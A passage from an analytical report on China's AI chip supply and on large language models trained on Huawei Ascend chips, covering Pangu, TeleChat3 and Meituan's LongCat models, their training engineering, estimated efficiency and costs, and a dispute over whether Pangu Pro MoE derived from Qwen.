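Huawei's revenue forecast also suggests a lower number. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs* reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. That is $8,000 per chip for 1.5 million chips, while Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT. The 950PR is probably cheaper, and Huawei may not include chips it uses in its own cloud in that figure, but this may not explain the whole difference.

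Computing power will also grow more slowly than the number of chips. A 910C has 79% of the computing power of an H100, and a 950 has about half, by the TPP measure in the export rules. The 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's forecast equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the computing power it expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. The SemiAnalysis figures for 2025 come to about 580,000 H100s by the same method. Huawei would thus make 86% more chips in 2026 than in 2025, but those chips would have only about 50% more computing power in total.

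Huawei admitted in September that Chinese customers want more chips than it can supply, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

### Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba

Morgan Stanley projected in May 2026 that Huawei would have 62% of China's AI chip market that year, followed by Cambricon with 14% and Baidu and Alibaba with about 5% each. The Next Web, which reports these figures, does not say whether they are shares of revenue or units, so they cannot be converted into numbers of chips.

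Some of these companies' chips have been used for training more than others, according to *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 数智前线. After Huawei, whose chips have been used to train several large language models, Baidu has the clearest record. It switched on a cluster of 34,000 of its Kunlun chips in April 2025 and trained Ernie 5.1 on Kunlun chips.

Cambricon's chips mainly run finished models. A large internet company that buys them told 数智前线 that it used them for inference, not to train large models. Some specialized industry models have reportedly been trained on them. Cambricon hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026. Its Siyuan 590 has about 80% of the A100's performance, so by McGuire's calculation, 300,000 of them would have 12% of the computing power of 800,000 910Cs. Like Huawei, Cambricon depends on SMIC for its dies, so the two compete for factory capacity.

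Alibaba began developing its accelerator, the PPU, in 2020. Chinese state television showed a cluster of about 10,000 PPUs in September 2025, and in May 2026 Alibaba released a new version, the Zhenwu M890, for both training and inference. 数智前线 names no large model trained on PPUs, but it reports that RoboBrain 2.5, a model for robots with 8 billion parameters, was trained on a cluster of about 1,000 chips from Moore Threads, a smaller chipmaker.

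## Pangu and TeleChat3: large models trained on Huawei Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend chips have the longest public record of any Chinese chips for training large language models. Most of the detail comes from technical reports by Huawei and by China Telecom, a state-owned phone company. The models in these reports have up to 1.1 trillion parameters, and much of the engineering makes up for the lack of software that Nvidia's customers already have.

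### Replacing Nvidia's software

Nvidia's CUDA platform includes large libraries of operators, which are tuned routines for steps such as matrix multiplication. Developers who train on Ascends use Huawei's counterparts:

| Task | On Nvidia chips | On Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the chip and running standard operators | CUDA | CANN |
| Moving data between chips | NCCL | HCCL, part of CANN |
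| Writing new operators | CUDA C++ | AscendC |
| Describing and training the model | PyTorch | PyTorch with an adapter called torch_npu, or Huawei's MindSpore |

The first step in moving from Nvidia to Ascend chips can be easy. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes an image and text model trained entirely on Ascends. Its developers loaded one module that redirects all CUDA calls to Huawei's software, so they did not have to rewrite those calls. They still had to adapt to a different set of operators, to combined operators that behave differently from Nvidia's, and to each chip's limited memory.

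To run fast, operators also have to suit the chip's layout. The Ascend 910B2, a version of the 910B, has 24 cores, according to *ENEC* (2026). Each core has one unit that multiplies matrices and two that do other work, such as adding up or gathering numbers. Those two can use only data that software has already loaded into a small buffer of about 192 kilobytes. Engineers have to divide each operator's work between these units and time the loading, so code tuned for Nvidia's chips helps little.

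In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) reports running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a version of it that also processes images, on a server with 16 Ascend 910s. This required twelve patches to Huawei's adaptation of vLLM, a popular inference program. Yu also had to switch off several features that speed up inference because they led to errors, and chip faults repeatedly crashed the program under sustained load. Yu tested only inference on a single server, so the results do not show how often a training cluster fails.

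Huawei assigned many staff to help early customers. In 2023 it formed a joint team with iFlytek, a Chinese company known for speech recognition. According to 数智前线, Huawei committed several hundred people, and more than 1,000 engineers worked at iFlytek's headquarters in Hefei at the peak. Huawei probably couldn't have given every customer this much help. iFlytek built Feixing-1, the first Chinese platform with 10,000 domestic AI chips, and trained its Spark models on Ascends. It plans to use 30,000 Ascends in a second cluster, Feixing-2, and had put the first three phases into commercial use by June 2026.

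### Choosing a model's shape by simulation

In May 2025, Huawei's Pangu team described its largest model at the time in *Pangu Ultra MoE*. The model has 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, making it slightly larger than DeepSeek-V3. Testing many designs at this size would have taken too much compute, so the team simulated them.

It first trained small models with about 20 billion parameters to choose the design of the experts. With the same amount of arithmetic per token, 256 experts per layer gave a clearly lower loss than 64 or 128, while 512 were barely better than 256. A shared expert also helped slightly.

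The team then listed about 10,000 combinations of depth, width, number of experts and other dimensions. For each one, a simulator used the properties of the Ascend 910B to add up the time for every calculation, memory access and transfer between chips. The simulator also tested different ways of splitting the work.

To test the simulator, Huawei trained a model with 4.2 billion parameters on 128 chips. One forward and backward pass took 3.40 seconds, compared with 3.03 in the simulation. For Pangu Ultra MoE itself, a pass took 17.20 seconds, compared with 15.49 in the simulation. The simulated times were about 10% too short in both tests, partly because Huawei simulated communication as overlapping perfectly with calculation. Huawei argues that this does not affect the ranking because it makes all designs look faster. That is reasonable, but two tests are not enough to establish that the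 error is the same for every design, and some of the leading designs differed by only 15% or less.

The winning design has 61 layers, a width of 7,680 and 256 experts per layer, of which each token uses 8. DeepSeek-V3 has the same dimensions except for a width of 7,168, and a design with exactly V3's dimensions was among the eight finalists. The similarity does not independently support DeepSeek's choices, because all eight finalists used its MLA attention and small experts. Huawei says the extra width suits the 910B because widening a model increases arithmetic more than memory traffic or communication, and the chip's arithmetic is fast relative to its memory and links.

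### Splitting the work across 6,000 chips

At 16 bytes per parameter, Pangu Ultra MoE would fill the memory of 180 Ascend 910Bs with 64 GB each before processing any text. Huawei divided it as follows:

- The eight chips in a server share the attention matrices of each layer. This is tensor parallelism, which DeepSeek avoided because of the H800's slow links.
- Sixteen groups of chips form a pipeline, and each group holds layers from two different parts of the model.
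- The experts of each layer sit on 32 chips in four servers, with eight experts per chip.
- Copies of this arrangement fill the rest of the cluster and work on different text.

Giving each group two parts of the model reduces the idle time of the pipeline bubble. If p is the number of groups, m the number of pieces in a batch and v the number of parts per group, then:

idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (v × m + p − 1)

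Huawei reports an idle share of about 19% with one part per group and 10.5% with two. The formula gives these values for 16 groups and 64 pieces.

Sending tokens to experts was a bigger problem because links between servers are much slower than links within them. The usual method sends each token separately to each of its 8 experts, which are often in another server. Huawei split this into two steps. Each chip first sends all its tokens once to the matching chip in each of the other three servers, whether or not those servers need them. The eight chips in each server then pass the tokens to the right experts over the faster internal links. This still cuts traffic between servers from 8 units per token to 3.

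The software carries out most of this communication (95%, according to Huawei) while the chips calculate. Like DeepSeek's DualPipe, it does this by pairing the forward pass of one piece of the batch with the backward pass of another, but it does not need a second copy of the parameters.

To save memory, the software discards some intermediate results and recalculates them when needed, as DeepSeek's did. Older methods discard all of a layer's intermediate results, but Huawei's discards only those that take up a lot of memory and are quick to recalculate, such as attention keys and values. Other results would take longer to recalculate, so the software moves them to the server's main memory and fetches them back shortly before the chips need them.

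Huawei also moved experts between chips during training, using software that predicts from recent batches which experts will receive the most tokens and spreads those experts across chips. This raised MFU by about 10%. The team did not want to drop tokens when an expert received too many. In tests with a common limit on tokens per expert, the 718-billion-parameter model would have dropped about 8% of tokens, compared with 6% for the 20-billion-parameter model.

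### Where the 30% MFU came from

The finished system reached an MFU of 30.0% on about 6,000 chips and processed 1.46 million tokens per second. Huawei's earlier setup, which it used as the baseline, reached an MFU of 18.9% and processed 0.61 million tokens per second on about 4,000 chips. Training was therefore 2.4 times as fast, partly because the finished system used 1.5 times as many chips.

Huawei gives the cumulative gain from each group of methods. Applied to the baseline of 18.9%, these gains work out as follows:

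| Methods added | MFU | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9% | |
| Selective recalculation and moving data to main memory | 21.9% | 16% |
| Overlapping communication with calculation | 24.3% | 11% |
| Keeping the CPU from delaying the chips | 28.2% | 16% |
| Combined operators | 30.0% | 6% |

The CPU mattered as much as memory because it issues instructions to the Ascend chips, which sit idle if it falls behind. A delay in one server can also make all the others in the cluster wait. The engineers reserved CPU cores for training, removed points where the chips had to wait for the CPU, and moved long calculations earlier so that the CPU could prepare the next instructions while they ran.

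The reported speed makes it possible to check the MFU with the compute formula:

6 × 39 billion × 1.46 million ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

That is about 57 trillion operations per second for each of 6,000 chips. Huawei's report on a smaller model, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), lists a peak of 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second for its training chips, which gives an MFU of 22%. Counting attention generously raised V3's MFU from 35% to 44%. The same adjustment would raise Pangu's to 28%, so Huawei's 30.0% is plausible. But V3's 35% should be compared with Pangu's 22%, not with Huawei's 30.0%. Some versions of the 910B are faster, with peaks of up to 400 trillion. If Huawei used chips that fast, Pangu's MFU would be only 14%.

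DeepSeek's H800s each did about 340 trillion useful operations per second, six times as many as an Ascend chip in Huawei's run. The H800 has a much higher peak speed, and DeepSeek could use 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the Ascend 910B does not support.

In late May, 赵 (2025) wrote in *华为揭秘国产算力+国产模型的全流程自主可控训练实践* that Huawei had reported raising MFU from 30% to 41% on a cluster of about 10,000 chips in less than a month. According to the article, Huawei further reduced delays from the CPU, improved its operators and distributed texts so that each chip had a similar amount of attention to compute. The article does not give the number of tokens per second, so readers cannot check the 41% in the same way.

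In Huawei's tests, Pangu Ultra MoE was about as good as DeepSeek's R1. It scored 81.3% on the AIME 2024 math competition, compared with 79.8% for R1, and 64.3% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, compared with 65.9% for R1.

### Pangu Pro MoE: an equal load for every chip

Pangu Pro MoE has 72 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active. Huawei pre-trained it on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 Ascends.

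Its router is designed to spread work evenly across chips. Each layer has 64 experts in eight groups of eight, and each group normally sits on its own chip. For each token, the router picks the best expert in each group instead of the best eight overall, so each chip gets the same amount of work. When Huawei simulated the usual method with 16 tokens and eight chips, the load was almost always uneven. Large batches even out some of these differences, so grouping helps most in inference, where batches can be small.

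But the router has less choice, because if a token's two best experts are in the same group, the token can use only one of them. There are about 4.4 billion ways to pick 8 of 64 experts, but only 8⁸, or 16.8 million, ways to pick one from each of the eight groups. Training still needs a penalty for uneven loads, because the router could otherwise favor the same expert in a group every time.

*Pangu Pro MoE* reports that grouping reduced the differences in load between chips by more than half during training. The remaining differences may have arisen because Huawei used more chips than groups. If it spread the experts as it did for Pangu Ultra MoE, each of the eight groups was split across two of the 16 chips. Grouping would then guarantee that every pair of chips had the same total load, but not that the two chips in a pair shared it equally.

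The report also gives a 35% relative gain in MFU. Huawei attributes it to methods developed for Pangu Ultra MoE, such as two-step communication and combined operators, and to a different split of the work, including tensor parallelism across eight chips where the baseline had used none. The figure therefore does not measure the effect of grouping. Huawei does not give the baseline MFU, so the increase could be from 20% to 27%, for example, or from 30% to 40.5%.

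### Did Pangu Pro MoE start from a Qwen model?

Huawei made Pangu Pro MoE open source on June 30, 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had not trained it from scratch. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun et al., 2025) argues that Huawei upcycled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means starting a mixture-of-experts model from the parameters of an ordinary model and then training it further.

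For each layer of a model, the method measures how widely the numbers in each of four attention matrices are spread (their standard deviation). This gives four curves across the model's layers. The method then rescales the curves so that only their shape matters and calculates how closely those of two models match, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also detected known cases of one model being derived from another, including a Qwen model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller one. However, correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues describe as natural variation among models that share training infrastructure and methods. If any of the pairs near 0.9 were trained separately, then 0.927 is weaker evidence that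 Pangu was derived from Qwen.

Zhang (2025) reported, as further evidence, that Huawei's published code contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group." The anonymous accuser claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on July 5, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Ascend chips (The Decoder) and had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). Reusing code would explain the copyright notice, because a developer can use Alibaba's code without copying its model's parameters.

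Outside researchers have since tested the method, though not on Pangu. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, found that it was right in 99.6% of cases on a benchmark of model relationships. They note that it gives only a similarity score, not the probability that a match is due to chance. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, write that HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub and that no neutral party could rerun it. They use the same statistic in their tool, but say it can only show that a model's parameters are "statistically consistent" with copying.

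The match is close enough to leave serious doubt about Pangu Pro MoE's origin, and Huawei did not explain it in its denial. Versions of the model saved in the first days of training could settle the question, because a model trained from scratch starts with random weights.

The allegation matters more for judging the model's quality than for judging the hardware. Yoon and colleagues argue that traces of Qwen survived the 13 trillion tokens of training that Huawei reported, so even by their account, the Ascend chips completed a long training run. By the compute formula, training on those tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 4,000 chips could complete in 65 days at Pangu Ultra MoE's training speed. But if the model started from Qwen, its benchmark scores partly reflect Alibaba's training. The allegation does not concern Pangu Ultra MoE.

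### TeleChat3 and errors that stop nothing

In December 2025, China Telecom's AI institute and Huawei jointly reported on a larger project. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 105 billion, 438 billion and 1.119 trillion parameters. They trained the largest on 8,192 Ascend chips using MindSpore. The report came out half a year before LongCat-2.0, which 数智前线 calls the first trillion-parameter model trained on a Chinese cluster.

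Much of the report is about numerical errors. When a chip crashes, the run stops, and engineers can restart it from a saved version. But when a chip produces a slightly wrong result, the run continues. The loss may keep falling for weeks while the model becomes worse than it should be, and by the time anyone notices, the compute has already been used. Yu found a bug of this kind in Huawei's inference software. When Yu split a model into two pipeline stages, the software merged streams of numbers that should have stayed separate and gave wrong output without an error message.

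China Telecom and Huawei first checked each operator against the same calculation on a CPU in 32-bit arithmetic. Some difference is normal, because computers round numbers and the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. The permitted error therefore grows with the length of the sum. For 16-bit operators, it is 0.004 for fewer than 2,000 additions and 0.1 for 10,000.

Extreme inputs can make a correct operator fail this test. One operator multiplied its inputs together, and its backward pass divided by one of them. When that input was extremely small, the division magnified a harmless rounding error beyond the limit. The engineers now keep test inputs above a minimum size.

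They then compared whole training runs on Ascends with runs on other, unnamed hardware. They started with a tiny model on a single chip and gradually added chips, layers and ways of splitting the work until the results no longer matched. If the loss is wrong at the first step, the error is in the forward pass. If it only goes wrong later, the likely cause is the backward pass or the parameter update.

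Before one run on thousands of chips, the loss differed substantially between the two platforms. The first loss was identical, so the engineers compared the intermediate results of the backward pass. They found that the chips had calculated everything correctly but the training frameworks applied weight decay differently. Weight decay shrinks parameters slightly at each step to keep them from growing too large, so even a small discrepancy adds up over a long run. Ant had found similar differences between platforms when it trained Ling.

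Changing how a run is split across chips can also introduce errors. For example, the chips may fail to add up their corrections, or may divide them by the wrong number. The engineers therefore repeat the comparison on a separate small cluster whenever they change the split. The comparison requires a correct run, so it cannot catch an error that first appears weeks into training a trillion-parameter model.

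### The gains from scheduling

Liu and colleagues report how much several changes sped up training:

| Change | Gain in training speed |
|---|---|
| Giving each pipeline group several parts of the model and overlapping communication | about 10% |
| Sending tokens to experts in two steps, as in Pangu Ultra MoE | about 15% |
| Reserving CPU cores for training | 10% to 15% on large clusters |
| Simplifying how servers manage memory access | 3% to 5% on 4,096 chips |
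| Changing the chips' power-saving settings | 25% to 30% on 4,096 chips |

The biggest gain came from fixing a problem caused by Huawei's own power-saving design. An Ascend chip lowers its clock speed when its operators are consistently very short, because the design treats this as a light workload. Mixture-of-experts models use many short operators to distribute tokens and collect results, so the chips slowed down during training. The team fixed this by changing the firmware, the software built into the chip. A customer without Huawei engineers on the project might never have found the cause.

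Long texts caused another imbalance. Developers often join several documents into one training text, and attention compares tokens only within the same document. A text containing one long document therefore takes more work than an equally long text containing many short ones. TeleChat3's software distributes the texts so that each chip gets a similar amount of attention work, but Liu and colleagues give no figure for the gain.

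They also automated how they split a model. Engineers had needed about seven days to find a good split for the 438-billion-parameter model, and the new tool took half a day. Its split was only 0.3% faster than the best manual one, so the tool mainly saved the engineers' time.

The gains in the table cannot simply be multiplied together, because the team measured them on different clusters and against different baselines. Liu and colleagues claim a high MFU but do not give the figure. They also omit the number of training tokens, so outsiders cannot calculate the MFU as they can for Pangu Ultra MoE.

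### Failed runs and total cost

Anyone can download the published models and test how good they are, but they can't tell from the parameters which chips a developer used, so they have to trust the developer. Huawei has an interest in the claims because it sells the chips, and its employees wrote or co-wrote all three reports. The details make the claims more believable, because few people would invent a power-saving bug that makes their own product look bad, and Pangu Ultra MoE's reported speed, step time and idle share are consistent with one another.

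The reports give little detail about what went wrong during the main runs, and they don't include the number of hardware failures, restarts or abandoned runs. High-Flyer, by contrast, published a year of errors from its A100 cluster. MFU is usually measured while a cluster is working, so a cluster with an MFU of 30% that is down for a fifth of the time effectively delivers 24%.

They also do not give a total cost, but a rough comparison is possible for pre-training alone. At 1.46 million tokens per second, Huawei's 6,000 Ascends would need 117 days, or 16.9 million chip-hours, to process V3's 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's H800s took 2.66 million chip-hours. Ant assumed a price of 7 yuan per hour for a chip that was probably Chinese and also had 64 GB of memory. At that price, the Ascend run would cost about $16 million, three times DeepSeek's $5.3 million for pre-training. An MFU of 41%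 would reduce the cost to about $12 million. Neither estimate includes the cost of the engineers who adapted the software.

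## LongCat-2.0: 1.6 trillion parameters on about 50,000 Chinese chips

On June 30, 2026, the food delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Meituan says it trained the model entirely on Chinese chips and also runs it on them. Meituan used more than 50,000 chips for the training, compared with the 8,192 Huawei Ascend chips that China Telecom had used half a year earlier to train a model with 1.1 trillion parameters.

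Meituan has published less about its training run than DeepSeek or Huawei did about theirs. It released a model card (*LongCat-2.0*) and a launch post, but Nugraha (*LongCat 2.0*, 2026) found no full technical report by August.

The model uses 33 to 56 billion parameters per token, averaging about 48 billion. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens. Two Chinese news reports give lower figures, with more than 30 trillion in 杨 (2026), *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, and 30 trillion in 王, *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练*. Pre-training took more than a month, according to Tabbit's summary of the launch post, *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026). Meituan reports that it never had to roll the model back to an earlier version because training had gone wrong.

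### Which chip it was

Meituan did not name the chip, but 数智前线 reports that it was a Huawei Ascend. *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) notes that Meituan mentioned using HCCL, Huawei's software for moving data between chips. Meituan would have little reason to use HCCL on another company's chips.

The Ascend 910C seems the most likely model. Meituan wrote that its accelerators have "significantly less per-device memory than an H800", which has 80 GB. xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, lists two more clues that outsiders have used, 64 GB of memory per die and network links of 200 gigabits per second. A 910C has 128 GB in total, but each of its two dies has 64 GB, so Meituan may be counting each die as a device. Meituan's clusters also consist of supernodes with up to 48 machines. With eight 910Cs per machine,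 a full supernode would have 384 of them, the same number as Huawei's Atlas 900 A3.

If this is right, Meituan's 50,000 "chips" are dies, and the cluster contains about 25,000 910Cs. Neither company has confirmed it.

### Keeping the cluster running

A single broken chip or link can stop a whole training run. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s had 57 uncorrectable errors in a year. At that rate, 50,000 chips would have one about every 31 hours. *三年蛰伏、匿名冲榜杀进全球前三，美团龙猫2.0能否改写“万亿级”参数模型国产算力新叙事？* (赵, 2026) cites an industry source who said that clusters of Chinese chips are not very stable in training.

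Meituan's software detects errors in HCCL, finds the faulty part and switches traffic to other links. It can also shrink the cluster during a run and enlarge it later, so training can continue during repairs. Repaired links must pass a stress test before returning to service. 杨 reports that these measures reduced the average daily failure rate by more than 70%, but Meituan does not say how many failures remained.

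Some faults give wrong numbers without stopping anything, as China Telecom and Huawei also found. They are hard to notice because even a healthy chip may give slightly different results when it repeats a calculation. When many cores work in parallel, the order of the additions can change, and this affects the rounding.

Meituan wrote deterministic operators, which always add numbers in the same order. Two runs of the same calculation must then agree in every bit, and any difference points to a fault. The engineers also made the chips add long lists of numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. With 4,096 numbers, each one passes through 12 additions instead of up to 4,095, so fewer rounding errors accumulate. According to 数智前线, Meituan wrote its own operators for attention, the experts and other parts of the model, and rewrote some basic ones to make them more precise.

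### Memory and scheduling

In a common training setup, which uses 16 bytes of memory per parameter, LongCat-2.0 would fill 400 devices with 64 GB each. Meituan trained it with the Muon optimizer, which needs less memory than that. A supernode of 384 910Cs has 768 dies, so a full copy of the model should fit inside one supernode, where the links are fastest. According to Tabbit, supernodes speed up training by about 30%.

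Like Huawei's Pangu team, the engineers also recalculated some intermediate results and moved data off the chips to save memory.

Meituan's design also lets the chips keep calculating while tokens travel to their experts. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts layer, the chips must wait for the experts' results. LongCat's layers have a second, dense path that does not depend on these results, so the chips can compute it in the meantime. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) introduced this design in an earlier 560-billion-parameter model.

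### Experts that do nothing

LongCat-Flash also introduced zero-computation experts, which return a token's numbers unchanged. The more of them the router picks for a token, the fewer real experts that token uses. During training, the router learns to use more computation on difficult tokens than on easy ones. Meituan also sends these experts padding, the filler that brings texts to the same length.

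Every token uses at least 33 billion parameters, 69% of the average, so some press reports exaggerate how much compute the model saves on simple tokens. 杨, for example, writes that they consume none.

Another 135 billion parameters are in a lookup table. Every language model looks up a list of numbers for each token. LongCat-2.0 also looks up lists for short sequences of up to five tokens, which takes memory but hardly any arithmetic. Meituan chose the table because more experts no longer helped. According to xyzlabs, adding 135 billion parameters' worth of experts brought almost no improvement. Excluding the table, about 97% of the model's parameters are idle on any one token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about as sparse, so other developers may also be close to the point where more experts stop helping.

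### Attention that suits the chips

LongCat-2.0's attention is based on DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which a small indexer chooses 2,048 earlier tokens for each new token to attend to. *LongCat Sparse Attention* describes two problems that Meituan's engineers found when they ran DeepSeek's method on their own accelerators.

The chosen tokens are scattered across memory. A core can fetch about 50 blocks of 512 bytes from memory at once, but one token's entry takes up only three blocks and fills three quarters of their space. The core therefore gets only 3/50 × 0.75, or 4.5%, of the possible memory bandwidth. The indexer also gets slower as texts get longer, taking 26% of an attention layer's time at about 4,000 tokens and 90% at a million.

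Meituan made three changes:

- The model always attends to the first 16 tokens and the latest 1,024, and the indexer chooses only the rest. About half of the tokens are then next to one another in memory. In training, this made the attention step up to 1.9 times as fast in the forward pass and 1.7 times in the backward pass.
- Two neighboring layers share one selection, which halves the indexer's work. Their own selections would overlap by only 57%, but one layer's choice still covers 93% of the other's attention. When four layers shared a selection, accuracy on long texts suffered.
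- For very long texts, the software first ranks pages of 128 tokens and then runs the indexer only on the best 1,024 pages. Meituan uses this for inference but not for training. At about 512,000 tokens, it makes the indexer 2.6 times as fast.

In tests on two smaller LongCat models, the new method was as accurate as full attention.

### How much of the chips' speed Meituan used

The compute formula gives the following for LongCat-2.0:

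6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about as much training compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro used and three times as much as V3 used. With 30 trillion tokens, it would be 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Meituan reports a steady speed of more than one trillion tokens per day. For each of 50,000 chips, that is:

6 × 48 billion × 1 trillion ÷ (86,400 × 50,000) ≈ 67 trillion operations per second

DeepSeek's H800s did five times as many, and the Ascends that trained Pangu Ultra MoE did about 57 trillion. The MFU depends on which chip Meituan used and how it counted:

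| One "chip" is | 16-bit peak (trillion operations per second) | Memory (GB) | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Ascend 910B, slower version | 256 | 64 | 26% |
| An Ascend 910B, fastest version | 400 | 64 | 17% |
| One die of an Ascend 910C | 390 | 64 | 17% |
| A whole Ascend 910C | 780 | 128 | 9% |
| An Ascend 950 | 500 | 128 or 144 | 13% |

The chips in the last two rows are unlikely because they have more memory than an H800. The best estimate is therefore 17%, about half the 35% that the same formula gives for V3. This estimate assumes that all 50,000 chips worked on this one run, they calculated in 16 bits, and the average token used 48 billion parameters. Counting attention as generously as DeepSeek did for V3 would raise the estimate to about 22%.

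The length of the run supports the reported speed, since 35 trillion tokens at one trillion per day take 35 days. But Meituan also mentions "millions of accelerator-days", and 50,000 chips running for 35 days come to only 1.75 million. If the run used two million or more, each chip averaged at most 58 trillion operations per second over the whole run, perhaps because of interruptions.

Meituan has not published its MFU. 杨 reports a gain, but the Chinese phrase can mean an increase either to 1.5 times the earlier value or by 1.5 times that value. The smaller gain is more plausible, because Meituan's launch post, as Nugraha quotes it, claims an improvement in training speed of only "over 35%". xyzlabs gives an MFU of more than 30%, but this seems to be a mix-up, because 赵 reports the same figure for a different project, in which a Shenzhen team post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 910Cs.

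### How good the model is

Meituan compared LongCat-2.0 with American models. It ran LongCat's tests itself and took many of the other scores from the competitors' own reports. Some of the results were:

| Benchmark | LongCat-2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 59.5 | 54.2 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line tasks) | 70.8 | 70.7 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
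| BrowseComp (web research) | 79.9 | 85.9 | 84.4 | 84.3 |
| GPQA-diamond (science) | 88.9 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 92.4 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (math) | 81.8 | 90.0 | 79.5 | 75.3 |

Outside opinion at release came mostly from developers who had used the model. They considered it close to Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent but behind Opus 4.8, according to 快科技's *全国产算力跑通！零NVIDIA含量* (2026). They rated it slightly ahead of Zhipu's GLM-5.1 at programming but behind GLM-5.2, which came out the same month. One user who had put 3.6 billion tokens through the model praised how well it followed instructions and kept to a plan, while another complained that it ignored prompts.

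From late April, Meituan offered a preview of LongCat-2.0 under the name Owl Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. It became one of the three most used models there, and many developers tried it before they knew it was Meituan's. Nugraha notes that Owl Alpha was free, though xyzlabs treats its popularity as evidence that developers were willing to pay for it.

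Meituan released the model's parameters on July 6. On the same day, Huawei and two smaller chipmakers, Moore Threads and MetaX, announced that their chips could run it, according to 东方财富网's *美团LongCat-2.0正式开源，国产芯片厂商集体同步适配* (2026).

### LongCat-2.5

On November 2, Meituan released LongCat-2.5, which has the same number of parameters as LongCat-2.0 but can also process images. *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破* (秦, 2026) reports that Meituan again did all of the training on Chinese chips, and places the model's scores between those of Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. On AutomationBench, a test of automated office tasks, LongCat-2.5 scored 51.8 and Opus 5 scored 50.3 (快科技, *美团发布新一代大模型LongCat-2.5*, 2026). On a newer version of Terminal-Bench, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5 (智东西, *美团发1.6万亿参数新模型，通用Agent测试超Opus-5，国产芯特别优化*, 2026). These are Meituan's own results, and by November the American companies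 had released stronger models than the ones in its comparison.

Much of the new engineering again deals with the chips' limited memory. Meituan split the model so that most communication stays inside a supernode, which made fine-tuning on long texts 86% faster per chip than with a simpler setup. For inference, it reduced both the experts' parameters and the numbers they process to 4 bits, so the chips handle about 40% more text in the same time than they would with 8 bits.

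### Why Meituan did it first

Meituan began adapting its software to Chinese chips early, in 2023, using about a thousand of them. According to 数智前线, it is one of Ascend's largest internet customers. It was also among the first companies to support Huawei's HarmonyOS operating system, and its chief executive, Wang Xing, has publicly backed Huawei's chip development. DeepSeek already had Nvidia chips and software built for them, and switching would have slowed its efforts to build the best model.

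Meituan has less to lose from such a delay than companies that sell access to their models, which could lose customers to better ones. Wang told investors in August that Meituan would not become a "token factory" and would use its models to support its main business. A model that is a few months behind the best can still write code for Meituan's engineers or help restaurants analyze their sales. Meituan also has no large cloud business, so unlike Alibaba, it can buy from Huawei without strengthening a direct competitor.

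Meituan could also afford the attempt. In March 2026, Wang said Meituan had probably invested more in AI than any other Chinese company without a cloud business. 王 says a second source of chips gives Meituan more control over its costs. Meituan was also concerned about supply, and no US rule can take away chips made in China. This account of Meituan's motives comes mostly from press analysis, and the company has not explained its decision in detail.

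### What it cost, and who could repeat it

Meituan has not disclosed the cost of the run. Using 50,000 chips for 35 days amounts to 42 million chip-hours, which would cost about $41 million at the 7 yuan per hour that Ant assumed for a chip with 64 GB of memory. H800s running as fast as they did in V3's training would need 8.2 million chip-hours for the same compute, or $16 million at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per hour. The run would thus cost about two and a half times as much on the Chinese chips, though both prices are assumptions and neither total includes failed experiments or three years of engineering.

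Buying the cluster costs far more than one training run. A system with 384 of Huawei's 910C chips reportedly costs $8.2 million. At that price, 25,000 chips would cost about $530 million and 50,000 about $1.1 billion. Such a cluster would also take 4% to 8% of the 600,000 910Cs that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026, so only a few companies could build one in the same year.

LongCat-2.5 does not prove that Meituan can repeat the run. Meituan describes it as building on LongCat-2.0, and the two models are the same size, so the engineers may have continued training from the old parameters. 秦 mentions several trillion tokens of additional training on long texts, a fraction of the original 35 trillion. A company without Meituan's three years of practice and close ties to Huawei would probably find the run harder to repeat, especially since Meituan has described its fault handling and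 operators only briefly.

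## DeepSeek's move toward Huawei chips

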